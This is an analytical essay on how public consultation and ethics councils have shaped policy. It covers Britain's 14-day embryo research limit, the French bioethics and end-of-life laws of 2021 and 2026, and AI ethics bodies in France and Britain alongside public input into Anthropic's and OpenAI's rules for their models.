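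On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days for embryo research. Applicants who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would write into the licence and enforce. The two days beyond the HFEA's figure of 28 are meant to cover the closure of the neural tube, which happens at about four weeks. The tube becomes the brain and spinal cord, and when it fails to close the child may have spina bifida.

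In June the council said its aim was "not to advocate for a particular outcome", but six months later it advocated one. It says its safeguards reflect what participants said mattered to them, which is true of the fixed limit and the oversight. But the council's expert working group, not the participants, chose 30 days after considering the dialogue along with other evidence, so it would be wrong to cite the summit as a public vote for that figure.

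Responses in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* were divided. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, thought the limit was a question for society, not science, and praised the council for including people whom such exercises usually miss. The ethicist Anna Smajdor said participants had learned about the benefits that impressed them from scientists, who stand to gain most directly and who had once promised cures from embryonic stem cells. The history of the hybrids supports her. A panel can hear from critics as well as enthusiasts, but it cannot independently check a forecast about research that nobody has done yet.

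### Embryo models

Newer research on embryo models may matter more than the number of days. These models are structures resembling an early embryo, which scientists can now make without an egg or sperm by getting stem cells to organise themselves. Scientists can make them in quantity, and they could help researchers study miscarriage or test whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy. In 2023 a team in Israel described one that resembled a 14-day embryo in many respects.

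The law does not say whether an embryo model is an embryo. Thompson notes that the word "embryo" appears about 300 times in the Act, but he calls its definition vague and arguably inadequate. The 14-day limit also fits the models badly. Warnock recommended it because anyone could count the days, but the models involve no fertilisation, so there is no obvious day to count from, and some skip the earliest stages altogether.

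In July 2024 the university research network Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code of practice. It forbids placing an embryo model in the womb of a woman or an animal, and sets up a committee to review projects and decide how long each may continue. Like the voluntary licensing scheme of the 1980s, the code has no legal force.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code for now but wants Parliament to amend the Act. The amendment would state that models are not embryos, ban their use to start a pregnancy, and let regulators try out forms of supervision on a small scale. The Council argues against treating models as embryos, and points to Australia, where a similar interpretation of the law has effectively stopped the research. The proposal is sensible for today's models, but a law that declares them different from embryos will be harder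 to defend if the models come to resemble embryos more closely. Researchers are still discussing which resemblances should count. In September 2026 Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed an ethical framework in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*. Starr (2026) discusses that framework.

### The position in late 2026

The 14-day limit is still the law. In July 2025 the health minister Baroness Merron said her department had "no current plans" to extend it (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). On 4 June 2026 Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked the Lords for a select committee and a draft bill, the procedure Parliament had used before the 2008 Act. Baroness Blake replied that the government had no time to reform the Act in the current session, but was considering its options and did not rule out a committee (Hansard, 2026).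 The Bishop of Chelmsford accepted that research past 14 days might lead to treatments but still wanted to keep the limit, arguing that an embryo's individuality bears on its moral status (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026).

Most of that debate was about other issues. Private patients now pay for 73 per cent of treatment, and many clinics belong to large commercial groups. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) objects that the regulator can restrict or remove a clinic's licence but cannot fine it, and has no authority over companies that arrange treatment online. One of these, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024. Lord Winston, a pioneer of embryo testing, told the Lords that the HFEA itself was no longer fit for purpose. The Act's ordinary powers over clinics, which hardly anyone argued about in 1990, have dated more than any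 other part of it.

### Why the limit lasted

The limit may have lasted so long because it was clear, as Warnock had insisted it should be. Participants in the 2026 summit evidently valued that clarity, since they wanted a fixed limit even though they disagreed about the number.

The other explanation is that for decades the limit did not hold back research. Smajdor suggests that it may never have been a moral constraint, only a "pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". Anyone who hopes to copy the rule, for instance as a limit on AI capability, needs to know which explanation is right, because a clear limit is much easier to design than one that does not hold back research.

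The decade since 2016 is a better test of the 14-day limit than the years before it, when no laboratory could keep embryos alive that long. Requests for a longer limit began the same year that embryos first lived for 13 days, which suggests that the limit had gone unchallenged more because it didn't yet restrict research than because people agreed with it. But the limit has continued to work now that it does restrict research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that researchers destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it and no longer because the embryos would die. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, says that the limit even discourages researchers from projects that come close to it (PET). The clarity of the limit must help explain why researchers comply, along with the licences and the threat of prison.

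Parliament has not changed the 14-day limit partly because doing so needs an Act, and no government since 2008 has found time for one. By contrast, ministers widened the permitted purposes of research and relaxed the ban on altered embryos, both of which they could change by regulations. In 1984 the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists asked for a limit that ministers could adjust, and Deech now suggests the same. If Parliament had agreed to this in 1990, the limit might well be 28 days by now.

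## France, 2018 to 2026: consultations on reproduction and assisted dying, and the laws that followed

The French parliament had to return to bioethics in 2018 because the 2011 law required a full review within seven years, preceded by a public debate. The CCNE launched the estates-general on 18 January 2018 with a budget of about €800,000. This was the first national consultation it had organised, as the health ministry had run the 2009 forums.

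According to the synthesis report that the CCNE published that June, the council picked nine topics. Seven came from science and medicine, including embryo research, genetic testing and, for the first time, artificial intelligence in health. The other two were reproduction and the end of life. The council didn't consider these two to be bioethics in the strict sense, but it wanted to hear people's views on them. They drew 69 per cent of all online contributions.

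### How people took part

The consultation website was open from 12 February to 30 April. The organisers posted 115 short proposals, and anyone who registered could mark each one "agree", "mixed" or "disagree", write arguments for or against it, or add a new proposal. Of 183,498 visitors, 29,032 took part. They left 64,985 contributions and cast 832,773 votes. A contractor read the arguments and grouped similar ones, ignoring how often each appeared.

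Regional ethics centres attached to university hospitals held 271 events, which about 21,000 people attended. Usually an expert introduced the subject and the audience then discussed it. About a third of the events were for young people such as school pupils and students, so the attendance figure is a poor measure of how many adults the debate reached.

The council also contacted 400 organisations and heard 154 of them for an hour each. These included 88 patients' associations and interest groups, 36 learned societies and nine religious or philosophical groups. Before its hearing, each organisation had to submit a text on the changes it wanted in the law, and the council published these texts.

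Louis Schweitzer, a former head of France's anti-discrimination authority, acted as ombudsman. He received 152 complaints about how the consultation was run and answered them in eleven public letters.

The consultation also had a citizens' committee of 22 adults. The polling company Kantar recruited them from lists of volunteers to reflect the country's mix of sex, age, occupation and region. The committee met for eight days over four weekends. Its main job was to watch and criticise the consultation, but it also studied two subjects it chose itself, the end of life and genetic testing before pregnancy.

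A single committee that spent much of its time monitoring the process was a limited version of the citizens' conferences that the 2011 law required, and more limited than the three panels of 2009. With only this committee, no group of trained citizens gave an opinion on access to IVF, the question that divided participants most.

The full council approved the synthesis report unanimously on 31 May. It then met eleven times over the summer to work out its own position, which it adopted in September as Opinion 129. The council explains in the introduction to *Avis 129* (CCNE, 2018) that it had stayed neutral while it listened and was now giving its own views again.

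Opponents of letting female couples and single women use donated sperm had reason to doubt that neutrality, because the council had published an opinion in favour of the change in June 2017, seven months before the launch. The synthesis report acknowledges that participants often cited this opinion. The council could still report fairly on arguments it disagreed with, and the report does give opponents a good deal of space.

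### What the votes on reproduction counted

Reproduction was the busiest topic on the website, with 17,559 participants, 29,106 contributions and 317,416 votes. Each vote was a click on one of many proposals, so the total can't be read like a referendum result. Participants voted about 18 times on average, and someone determined to oppose every change could vote far more often than someone who cared about only one.

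The participants were also self-selected. Groups opposed to wider access to IVF mobilised heavily, and Catholic associations held many meetings of their own, which the council left out of its count. The synthesis report warns that activists and people who already know the subject are the readiest to speak, and that the number of comments in favour of a position does not indicate how much support it has in the population. The CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, said that activists had a strong presence and that the debate had reached too few people outside the cities. An IFOP poll for the newspaper *La Croix* in January 2018 found about 60 per cent of the public in favour of access for female couples, a majority that the comments on the website did not reflect.

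The council's aim of collecting arguments was sensible, but the website did not suit that aim, because it put "agree" and "disagree" buttons under every proposal and published the totals. If the organisers did not intend to use the votes, they would have done better not to collect them, since the losing side could later claim that the government had ignored a majority.

### From the consultation to the law of 2021

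The government presented its bill in July 2019. The Senate resisted much of it, but the National Assembly, which has the last word, passed it on 29 June 2021 by 326 votes to 115. It became law on 2 August 2021, about three years after the review was due. Parliament had also missed the previous two review deadlines.

The table compares four of the main questions.

| Question | Participants in 2018 | CCNE's Opinion 129 | Government's position | Law of 2021 |
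|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF and donor insemination for female couples and single women | Deeply divided, with extra doubts about single women and public funding | In favour, as in 2017 | Emmanuel Macron supported it in his 2017 campaign | Allowed, and covered by public health insurance |
| Embryo research | Many website users opposed it entirely; scientists wanted looser rules for stem cells | Separate, lighter rules for embryonic stem cells | No campaign promise | Lighter rules for stem cells; 14-day limit for embryos |
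| Genetic tests | Website users were wary of wider screening; specialists wanted more | Offer screening before pregnancy to anyone who wants it; check IVF embryos for abnormal chromosome numbers | No campaign promise; the health minister opposed wider embryo testing in 2019 | Neither allowed |
| Surrogacy | Widely rejected, though some wanted medical exceptions | Keep the ban | Macron had ruled it out | Ban kept |

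### Access to IVF

Supporters of wider access argued mainly from equality. A single woman could adopt a child but could not use a sperm donor, and women who could afford it went abroad for treatment while others went without. Opponents replied that male-female couples were different because doctors were treating an illness. But clinics already treated many such couples whose infertility was unexplained, so the line between medical and social need was less clear than opponents suggested.

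The opponents' deeper objection was that the state would be helping to bring children into the world without a father. Some argued that existing studies were too weak to rule out psychological harm, while supporters found the foreign research reassuring. Better studies could settle the question of harm but not the whole dispute, because many opponents believed that a child has a right to a father even if it would do well without one.

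Many also feared that the same argument from equality would lead to surrogacy for male couples. Several of the professionals the council heard disagreed. They thought a legislator could refuse surrogacy without treating gay men and lesbians unequally, because it requires another woman to carry the pregnancy and hand over the child.

Many people who accepted access to assisted reproduction for female couples hesitated over single women, because they thought one parent would be more vulnerable to poverty and isolation. Most contributors to the website also opposed public funding where there was no medical infertility. Parliament included single women anyway and made public insurance pay for everyone. If participants had shaped the reform, they would probably have done so on these two points, where even supporters wanted more caution. Macron had supported wider access before the consultation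 began, the council had advised it, and the law largely followed that position.

The consultation may have had more effect on a less prominent question, whether healthy women could freeze their eggs. In 2017 most of the council's members had found this hard to defend. At the 2018 hearings, doctors agreed almost unanimously that the law should allow egg freezing but not encourage it. Opinion 129 then took nearly the same position, and parliament adopted it. The council's membership had partly changed since 2017, but that alone is unlikely to explain the similarity.

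Contributions to the consultation website leaned against egg freezing. Several contributors feared that employers would press women to postpone having children. The 2021 law addresses this objection by forbidding employers to pay for the procedure, but legislators could easily have thought of the ban without the consultation, since American technology companies had been offering to pay for egg freezing since 2014.

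Almost everyone agreed that parents should not hide the use of a donor from their children, but people disagreed about whether the child should learn the donor's name. Young people at the regional meetings especially wanted children to have access to information about their origins, while many of the medical societies preferred to release only details that did not identify anyone. The law went further than those societies wanted, and clinics may now accept only donors who agree that a child can learn their identity as an adult.

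### Embryos, genes and surrogacy

Embryo research drew 11,816 participants on the website, but only two of the 271 regional events dealt with it. The council received no report from one event, and participants at the other discussed the status of the embryo in general terms. On the website, many people repeated that an embryo is a human being from fertilisation and that nobody should destroy one for research. Many of them also argued that scientists could use reprogrammed adult cells instead. The learned societies answered that those cells were not yet a reliable substitute.

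Scientists asked for the law to stop treating embryonic stem cells like embryos, because some of the cell lines were twenty years old and could no longer develop into an embryo by themselves. Under the 2021 law, researchers who use such cells only have to declare their project to the Agence de la biomédecine, which can object. Research on embryos still needs the agency's permission. The scientists also asked for clear permission to alter an embryo's genes in the laboratory, and parliament removed the ban that prevented this.

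The previous law set no limit on how long a laboratory could grow an embryo. The new one set a limit of 14 days, three years before Britain's regulator recommended doubling Britain's own 14-day limit. People who disagreed about embryo research had still wanted the law to set absolute limits, and parliament gave both sides one here.

The pattern was different for genetic tests, where Parliament rejected two measures that the council supported. Doctors wanted a trial in which laboratories would check IVF embryos for missing or extra chromosomes, to avoid transfers that would probably end in miscarriage. Many website users saw any wider testing of embryos as a step towards eugenics and preferred better support for disabled children. The council backed the trial and also proposed that anyone planning a child should be able to find out whether they carried a serious inherited disease.

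The health minister, Agnès Buzyn, also warned deputies of eugenics in 2019, and the government had a majority, so it hardly needed the website's help to defeat an amendment. The defeat is therefore weak evidence that the public prevailed over the experts. The specialists did win a smaller change. Doctors may now carry out genetic tests on someone who has died if the result could help relatives, an idea that nobody else seems to have raised, according to the synthesis report.

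Participants, the council and the government all wanted to keep the ban on surrogacy, so the outcome cannot show which of them had influence. For children born to surrogates abroad, some participants wanted France to recognise both intended parents automatically, while others wanted those parents punished. Macron's 2017 programme had promised recognition. In October 2019 deputies voted for it against the government's wishes, and the government made them vote again a few days later to reverse the result. The final law made recognition harder, so a parent with no genetic link to the child generally has to adopt.

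On these questions, parliament followed the government wherever the government had a firm view. The hearings mattered more on technical points, where specialists could name the clause they wanted changed and few politicians had a position to defend. It is much harder to find a provision that passed because of the 29,032 people who took part on the website. This is partly because the council merged their arguments, gave no weight to how many people made each one, and had no panel of citizens to turn them into a recommendation on IVF or embryos.

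### The clause on algorithms

Thirty regional meetings covered artificial intelligence and robots in health, and 4,512 people took part in the online discussion of the topic. Most participants welcomed software that could read scans or suggest a diagnosis, and some hoped it would help in areas with too few doctors. Participants also worried that doctors would simply follow the machine. They repeatedly asked that a doctor make the final diagnosis, explain it to the patient and remain responsible for it. They firmly rejected giving robots legal personality because they thought it would let people pass responsibility to a machine.

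Participants had fewer ideas about what to put in a law. The more precise proposals came from public institutions, including the data protection authority and the body that evaluates medical products. These institutions wanted designers to make results as explainable to users as possible, and patients to know enough about an algorithm's part in a proposed treatment to give meaningful consent. Almost no companies took part, and only one specialised start-up gave evidence despite the council's invitations.

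Opinion 129 recommended writing a guarantee of human supervision into law and telling patients in advance when their care involved artificial intelligence. Article 17 of the 2021 law covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from large amounts of data. A health professional who decides to use one for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must make sure that the patient has been told of its use and is told of any resulting interpretation. Professionals must have access to the patient data the system used and to its results. The designers must make sure that users can understand how the system works.

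The article is close to what the institutions and the council had asked for, but weaker in some respects. It does not require separate consent to the use of the algorithm, oblige a hospital to offer the same care without it, or set a penalty for failing to inform the patient. A patient who learns that software helped to read a scan may not be able to do much with the information. The idea had another source in addition to the consultation, since European data protection rules that took effect in May 2018 already gave people some rights to know how automated systems used their data. Still, the earlier bioethics laws had not covered artificial intelligence. The council put it on the agenda in 2018, and three years later the law included a duty to inform patients.

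### The end-of-life convention

The 2018 consultation had also covered the end of life. Participants agreed that many people in France die badly and that palliative care, which relieves the suffering of seriously ill patients, was far too scarce. They disagreed about assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it. The learned societies representing health professionals opposed both, arguing that deep sedation until death, which a 2016 law had authorised, could relieve even the worst suffering. Supporters of change answered that sedation did not help people with degenerative diseases who might have years to live. Opinion 129 advised leaving the law as it was.

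In September 2022 the council changed its position, concluding in Opinion 139 that assistance in dying could be allowed ethically under strict conditions, although some members dissented. Macron announced a citizens' convention the same day, and the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, asked it whether the existing rules suited the situations people faced at the end of life or needed to change.

The convention had 184 members. Organisers recruited them by calling random telephone numbers, with quotas for sex, age, region, type of locality, education and occupation. Nobody could volunteer, but those who were called could refuse, so some self-selection remained. Members met for 27 days over nine sessions between December 2022 and April 2023, while the 2018 committee met for eight days. They heard from doctors, patients, religious leaders and people from countries with different laws.

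About 76 per cent of those who voted supported some form of active assistance in dying, but they disagreed about which form. Some 40 per cent wanted patients to choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia, while 28 per cent wanted assisted suicide as the rule and euthanasia as an exception. The convention's report also set out the reasons of the quarter who opposed any change. Unlike the totals from the 2018 website, these figures show what a varied group concluded after months of listening to both sides.

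The convention shared a weakness with the 2018 consultation, in that opponents of assisted dying, like opponents of wider access to IVF before them, faced an organiser that had already published a view against theirs. The CCNE's synthesis report lists the convention's host, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, among the institutions that had favoured legalisation in 2018. The host did not vote, however, and members could question whomever they liked.

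Macron received the members on 3 April 2023 and promised a bill by the end of the summer, but ministers did not approve one until April 2024. Deputies were still debating it when Macron dissolved the Assembly that June, and the bill lapsed. In 2025 deputies started again with two separate texts, one on palliative care and one on assisted dying. The Senate opposed the assisted dying text, but the Assembly had the final say and adopted it in mid-July 2026.

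The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, referred the text to the Constitutional Council himself to secure the law on several sensitive points, above all human dignity, according to LCP's *Aide à mourir*. The Council upheld the whole law, with reservations, on 14 August, and Macron signed it on 18 August. It will take effect only after the government issues several decrees, and ministers were aiming for early 2027.

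The law allows an adult patient who asks for help and meets five conditions to use a lethal drug. Patients must normally take it themselves, and a doctor or nurse may give it only to those who physically cannot, as 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) explains. According to 24matins, the Constitutional Council's three reservations concern the conscience clause, which lets professionals refuse to take part. Participants in the 2018 consultation had wanted such a clause if the law ever changed, whether or not they supported the change.

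Macron said the Constitutional Council's decision completed an "exemplary" democratic debate (RTL, *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions*, 2026). Parliament accepted the principle that three-quarters of the convention had supported, but not the model that the largest group had preferred, in which the patient chooses who gives the drug. The law is closer to the model that 28 per cent had chosen and to Opinion 139, both of which started from assisted suicide.

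The convention probably made the issue harder to drop, but it did not set the direction. Macron had said in March 2022, during his re-election campaign, that he personally favoured moving towards the Belgian model, which allows euthanasia, and polls had shown large majorities for a change for years. The convention's conclusions were still under consideration after the National Assembly had been dissolved and under the fifth prime minister since it had met. An open website could hardly have had that effect, because critics would have correctly pointed out that it represented only the people who had used it.

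### The reform everyone wanted

Parliament passed the companion law on palliative care almost unanimously, and it took effect on 26 May 2026. A 1999 law had already guaranteed a right to such care, and Lombard (2026), a professor of public law, asks in *Lois sur la fin de vie* what the new law will add. Lombard thinks the main change is the emphasis on care outside hospital. Care homes, where a quarter of those who die in France spend the end of their lives, will have to make agreements with mobile palliative teams.

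Some opponents of assisted dying fear that patients will ask to die because they cannot get palliative care. Under the August law, when a patient asks for help in dying, the doctor must explain palliative care and make sure the patient can have it if they want it. Lombard thinks the fear reflects a misunderstanding of how the two laws fit together. Lombard is right about the legal duty, but a doctor cannot provide a service that does not exist locally. In 2023 France's national audit office found that, at the current rate, giving every general practitioner further training in palliative care would take more than a century.

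Better palliative care was the only demand that participants on every side made in 2018, and the CCNE repeated it in 2022. It already had public support but needed money and trained staff, which neither a citizens' panel nor an ethics council can supply.

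## 2016 to 2026: ethics councils and citizen deliberation for AI

The French estates-general of 2018 considered artificial intelligence only in health. In July 2019 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, to set up a pilot committee on the ethics of digital technology as a whole. Britain had appointed the board of a similar body eight months earlier. France has since made its committee permanent, while Britain wound its body down in stages and shared out the staff in January 2025. Neither country gave its council any power over AI developers.

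### The French pilot committee

The pilot committee, the CNPEN, began in December 2019 under the CCNE's auspices and worked much as the CCNE did, meeting monthly to debate drafts from its working groups (CNPEN, 2022). Its members were digital specialists from universities and companies, philosophers, doctors and lawyers, and some also sat on the CCNE.

By 2024 CNPEN had published nine opinions on subjects such as driverless cars, chatbots, facial recognition and the metaverse. It wrote two of them with the CCNE, on AI in medical diagnosis and on health data platforms. *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* (2023) is the opinion most relevant to frontier AI. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, requested it in February, less than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the committee adopted it on 30 June.

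The committee started from the German philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that people's power to act through technology grows faster than their ability to foresee the results. It thought society would need decades to absorb a technology that was changing much faster than that.

It also explained where a chatbot's values come from. Developers add filters against content such as hate speech. They also have people rate the model's answers according to the developers' instructions, then train the model to favour the answers those people prefer. Engineers and raters were therefore already deciding what chatbots would and wouldn't say to the public. The committee objected that "this process is neither transparent nor verified."

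The committee made 22 recommendations, ten for designers and twelve on governance. It said designers should study a model's unexpected behaviour before releasing it, possibly with an independent team that tries to provoke dangerous answers, and publish the results with the model. It also said the law should require designers to add a watermark so that users can tell the model's output from human work. It recommended that schools adopt generative AI only after studies of its effects on learning.

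The committee also wanted to influence the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft. The draft would ban some uses of AI, impose detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, and require only transparency where the risk was limited. The committee recommended treating commercial foundation models, the large general models that developers build other products on, as high-risk.

The committee turned to bioethics when it considered whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download. Biologists face a similar problem with research that could help someone cause harm, and the committee thought several of the CCNE's 2019 recommendations on such research applied to AI. But it did not propose licensing. It noted that the draft Act relied on companies to declare their own compliance and did not require them to ask permission, and none of the committee's 22 recommendations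 would have changed that. The HFEA, by contrast, has to approve an embryo project before it starts.

The committee published a list of the seven people it interviewed: three government officials, a director of France's public supercomputing organisation, two Google employees and a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It interviewed no teachers, parents or consumer groups, although it made recommendations about schools and had time to interview a teacher even in a short inquiry of four months.

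The committee described AI equal or superior to human intelligence as an "unattainable but still fascinating horizon", a judgement that has become harder to defend. It argued that talk of such AI drew attention away from concrete problems and gave the companies more influence in debates about regulation. Its point about the companies' interests was fair, but it did not explain why this level of AI was unattainable. In January 2026 a British minister told the Lords that some experts expected such AI by 2030. The committee dismissed the possibility and made no recommendation on whether anyone should build such a system.

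The French committee's influence on the AI Act is hard to establish. The final Act, approved in 2024, gave developers of general-purpose models a separate set of duties rather than classing the models as high-risk. It requires developers to mark generated content so that software can detect it, much as the committee had wanted. But the European Parliament had proposed extra duties for generative AI before the committee reported, and the committee was one of a great many groups offering views during a negotiation between 27 countries.

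### The permanent committee

A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced the pilot with a permanent committee, the CCNEN. The committee's announcement, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), called France the first nation to have a national committee of this kind for digital technology. The British government had made almost the same claim about its own body in 2018. In its *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*, the older CCNE compared the new committee's creation to its own 41 years earlier.

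The CCNEN can choose its own subjects or take questions from the president, ministers, universities and some foundations. It publishes opinions and can organise public debates. It has a chair and twenty members, in equal numbers of men and women. They serve for three years and can be reappointed once. Ministers propose seven of the members.

Claude Kirchner, who had directed the pilot, became the committee's president in February 2025, but the prime minister did not appoint the members until that September, more than fifteen months after the decree. CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) lists them and who proposed each one. Most are academics or researchers, and six had served on the pilot. The two seats that the decree reserved for civil society went to a judge and to the public affairs director of a mutual insurer for hospital staff.

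The government copied the CCNE's way of working for the CCNEN but left out the seats for philosophical and spiritual traditions and for associations such as patients' groups. People who use AI at work or have lost a job to it have no equivalent seats, although one member belongs to a trade union's working group on AI.

Members are unpaid, and the committee depends on the CCNE for its administration and finances. It was created by decree, which a later prime minister could repeal without a vote in Parliament. But the CCNE was also created by decree, and it has lasted more than forty years.

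The CCNE has meanwhile gained a right to be consulted that the CCNEN lacks. Since April 2024, a health minister who wants to restrict visits to hospitals or care homes during a health emergency has had to obtain the CCNE's reasoned opinion first. The minister can ignore the opinion, but the CCNE can publish it, so the minister may have to defend that choice. Under the CCNEN's decree, ministers may consult it about AI but don't have to.

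The CCNEN's first opinion came out in April 2026, nearly two years after the decree. CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026) covers devices that measure or alter nervous system activity, often using AI. The councils wanted the law to ban invasive devices except for medical purposes, treat brain data as sensitive personal data, and prevent employers from using it to discriminate. They thought the benefits outside medicine were uncertain and that people sometimes overestimated what the devices could do.

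This advice is more likely to become law than the pilot's was, because the councils directed it at a law already due for revision. They asked for a place on the agenda of the 2026 estates-general, and CCNE covered both neuroscience and AI in the opinion it published afterwards.

A commission on generative AI worked under a separate advisory council, the Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology (CIANum). On 10 November 2026 the French president received the commission's report on the vulnerabilities that generative AI creates or worsens, according to Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). Serena Villata, a computer scientist who also sits on the CCNEN, co-chaired the commission (CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*), and the members named by CIANum include a second person from the CCNEN. The commission's topics included children who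 let a chatbot do their thinking, adults who become attached to a chatbot that flatters them, and toys containing AI.

Shared members may help the two councils avoid contradicting each other. But when two advisory bodies have similar briefs, one can displace the other, as happened to the US Ethics Advisory Board in 1980.

### Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The British government consulted in 2018 on a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Centre would look for gaps in regulation, agree codes of good practice and advise ministers on what to do about data and AI. The government promised in the consultation paper to put the Centre on a statutory footing as soon as possible, and said this would be "critical" to its independence and authority.

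More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. Most agreed that the Centre should not be a regulator, and many wanted it to report to Parliament. Companies feared that it would focus too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried instead that a body with close links to business might not challenge unethical practice. Ministers answered that ethics and innovation supported each other. That is often true, but a council is most useful when the two conflict.

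In November 2018, ministers announced the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, chaired by Roger Taylor (UK government, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018). They described the Centre's form as interim and repeated that they would seek a statute for it "at the earliest appropriate opportunity". Until then, the chair had to agree each year's work programme with the secretary of state for digital, culture, media and sport.

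Ministers abandoned the promise in September 2021. John Whittingdale, the minister for data, said that the Centre's existing status was adequate and that the government was not planning a statutory footing "at this time" (UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021)). The Centre would not report to Parliament separately from its department either. In under three years, it had gone from an adviser that was supposed to become independent to a unit whose main job was to put the government's own data and AI policy into practice.

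The Centre's advisory board closed next, on 9 September 2023, without a public announcement. The Record found that officials had updated the board's web page in a way that sent no alert to subscribers. According to Computer Weekly, former members said the government's attitude had shifted under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. By then the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was more interested in catastrophic risks from future AI than in the uses of AI that the board had focused on, such as predicting welfare fraud.

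In February 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name the UK government said reflected its mission more accurately (UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). Eleven months later the unit announced on its blog that it was being broken up (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025)). Staff working on AI in public services joined the Government Digital Service, those working on ways to check AI systems joined a unit for AI opportunities, and the team that studied public attitudes moved to digital inclusion. A minister, Ian Murray, confirmed the break-up in a written answer in October 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025)).

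The Centre therefore never got its statutory footing. Its useful work included a transparency standard for public bodies that use algorithms and a collection of techniques for checking AI systems. These help organisations that have already decided to use AI use it more responsibly. When Baroness Harding complained in January 2026 that nobody was working out what AI models should do, the public body closest to having that job had not existed for a year.

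A statute might not have saved the Centre, since Canada's Parliament closed the country's fertility agency even though it had one. But with one in place, ministers would have had to justify closing the Centre publicly, and they could not have removed its board by quietly editing a web page.

### Rules for chatbots from the public

Two of the leading AI developers have asked members of the public about the rules they write for their own models. The councils in Paris and London had no say in those rules.

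In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They wanted a sample that roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Its software identifies groups of people with similar opinions.

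The design resembled that of the 2018 French consultation website, but Anthropic recruited a sample instead of letting anyone join, so it could treat the totals as at least a rough guide to American opinion. Polis does not let participants reply to one another, so they could judge other people's rules without having to hear or answer an argument. This made the exercise closer to a survey than to a citizens' panel.

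*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers turned the most popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to follow during training. They compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on the company's. The public's model showed less social bias and was just as good at language and mathematics. This is reasonable evidence that rules from the public need not make a model worse. It doesn't settle whether the public chose well on questions where people's values conflict, because no test has the right answers to those.

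Anthropic did not have to use the result in its products, and it used only a little of it. In March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude models.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much fuller text, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for its general-access models. It acknowledged that some models it builds for specialised uses do not fully fit the document. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique written for the *California Law Review*, objects to the company's final authority, concluding that "Anthropic decides." It points out that the constitution ranks Anthropic above the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it.

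Their deeper complaint is about the constitution's thoroughness. They argue that the more questions a company answers in such a document, the more it appears to have settled matters the public should still be debating. For example, they think legislatures and treaties should decide whether armed forces should use AI to identify bombing targets, however principled a chief executive may be.

OpenAI takes a more favourable view of detailed rules, and calls its own the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that clear rules give more people something concrete to examine and question. This is true, because people can't object to a rule they haven't seen, but customers who can read the rules and complain about them still have no vote on them.

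OpenAI has also tried to collect opinions more systematically. It first ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). It then surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports that respondents mostly agreed with the Spec and that OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed.

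OpenAI's account is the clearest evidence so far of public input changing the rules of widely used AI models. But a thousand people is a small sample for the whole world. Split equally among twenty countries, it would be about fifty people per country, and even a random sample of fifty has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Such a survey can reveal a rule that people almost everywhere dislike, but not much about how countries differ.

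OpenAI also decided itself which disagreements to act on. In the 1970s, the American health secretary had to publish reasons for rejecting the National Commission's advice, but no law puts a similar duty on an AI company. A company can also stop consulting the public at any time. Changing a rule does not by itself change how a model behaves. OpenAI reported alongside its pilot studies that its models followed the Spec better than before but still had significant room for improvement.

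### Setting an agenda

Public consultation can also help an advisory body decide what to work on. From 9 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, CIANum ran an open consultation in France on people's priorities and concerns about digital technology and AI. The council was drawing up its programme for the year and promised to base its 2026 opinions on the results.

The participants were self-selected, as they were on the 2018 bioethics website, but that matters less when a council is looking for topics, because one teacher or nurse may describe a problem that everybody else has missed. Self-selection would become a problem again if the council ranked its priorities by how many people mentioned each one.

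Some campaigners want citizens to help set the international agenda too. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a report whose summary the Social Science Research Council republished, proposes linking local and national deliberations around the world to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance and to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. At certain "docking points", officials would consider the citizens' conclusions. The idea draws on experience with climate policy. Its supporters argue that people in much of the world already live with AI's effects but have had almost no part in discussions about governing it.

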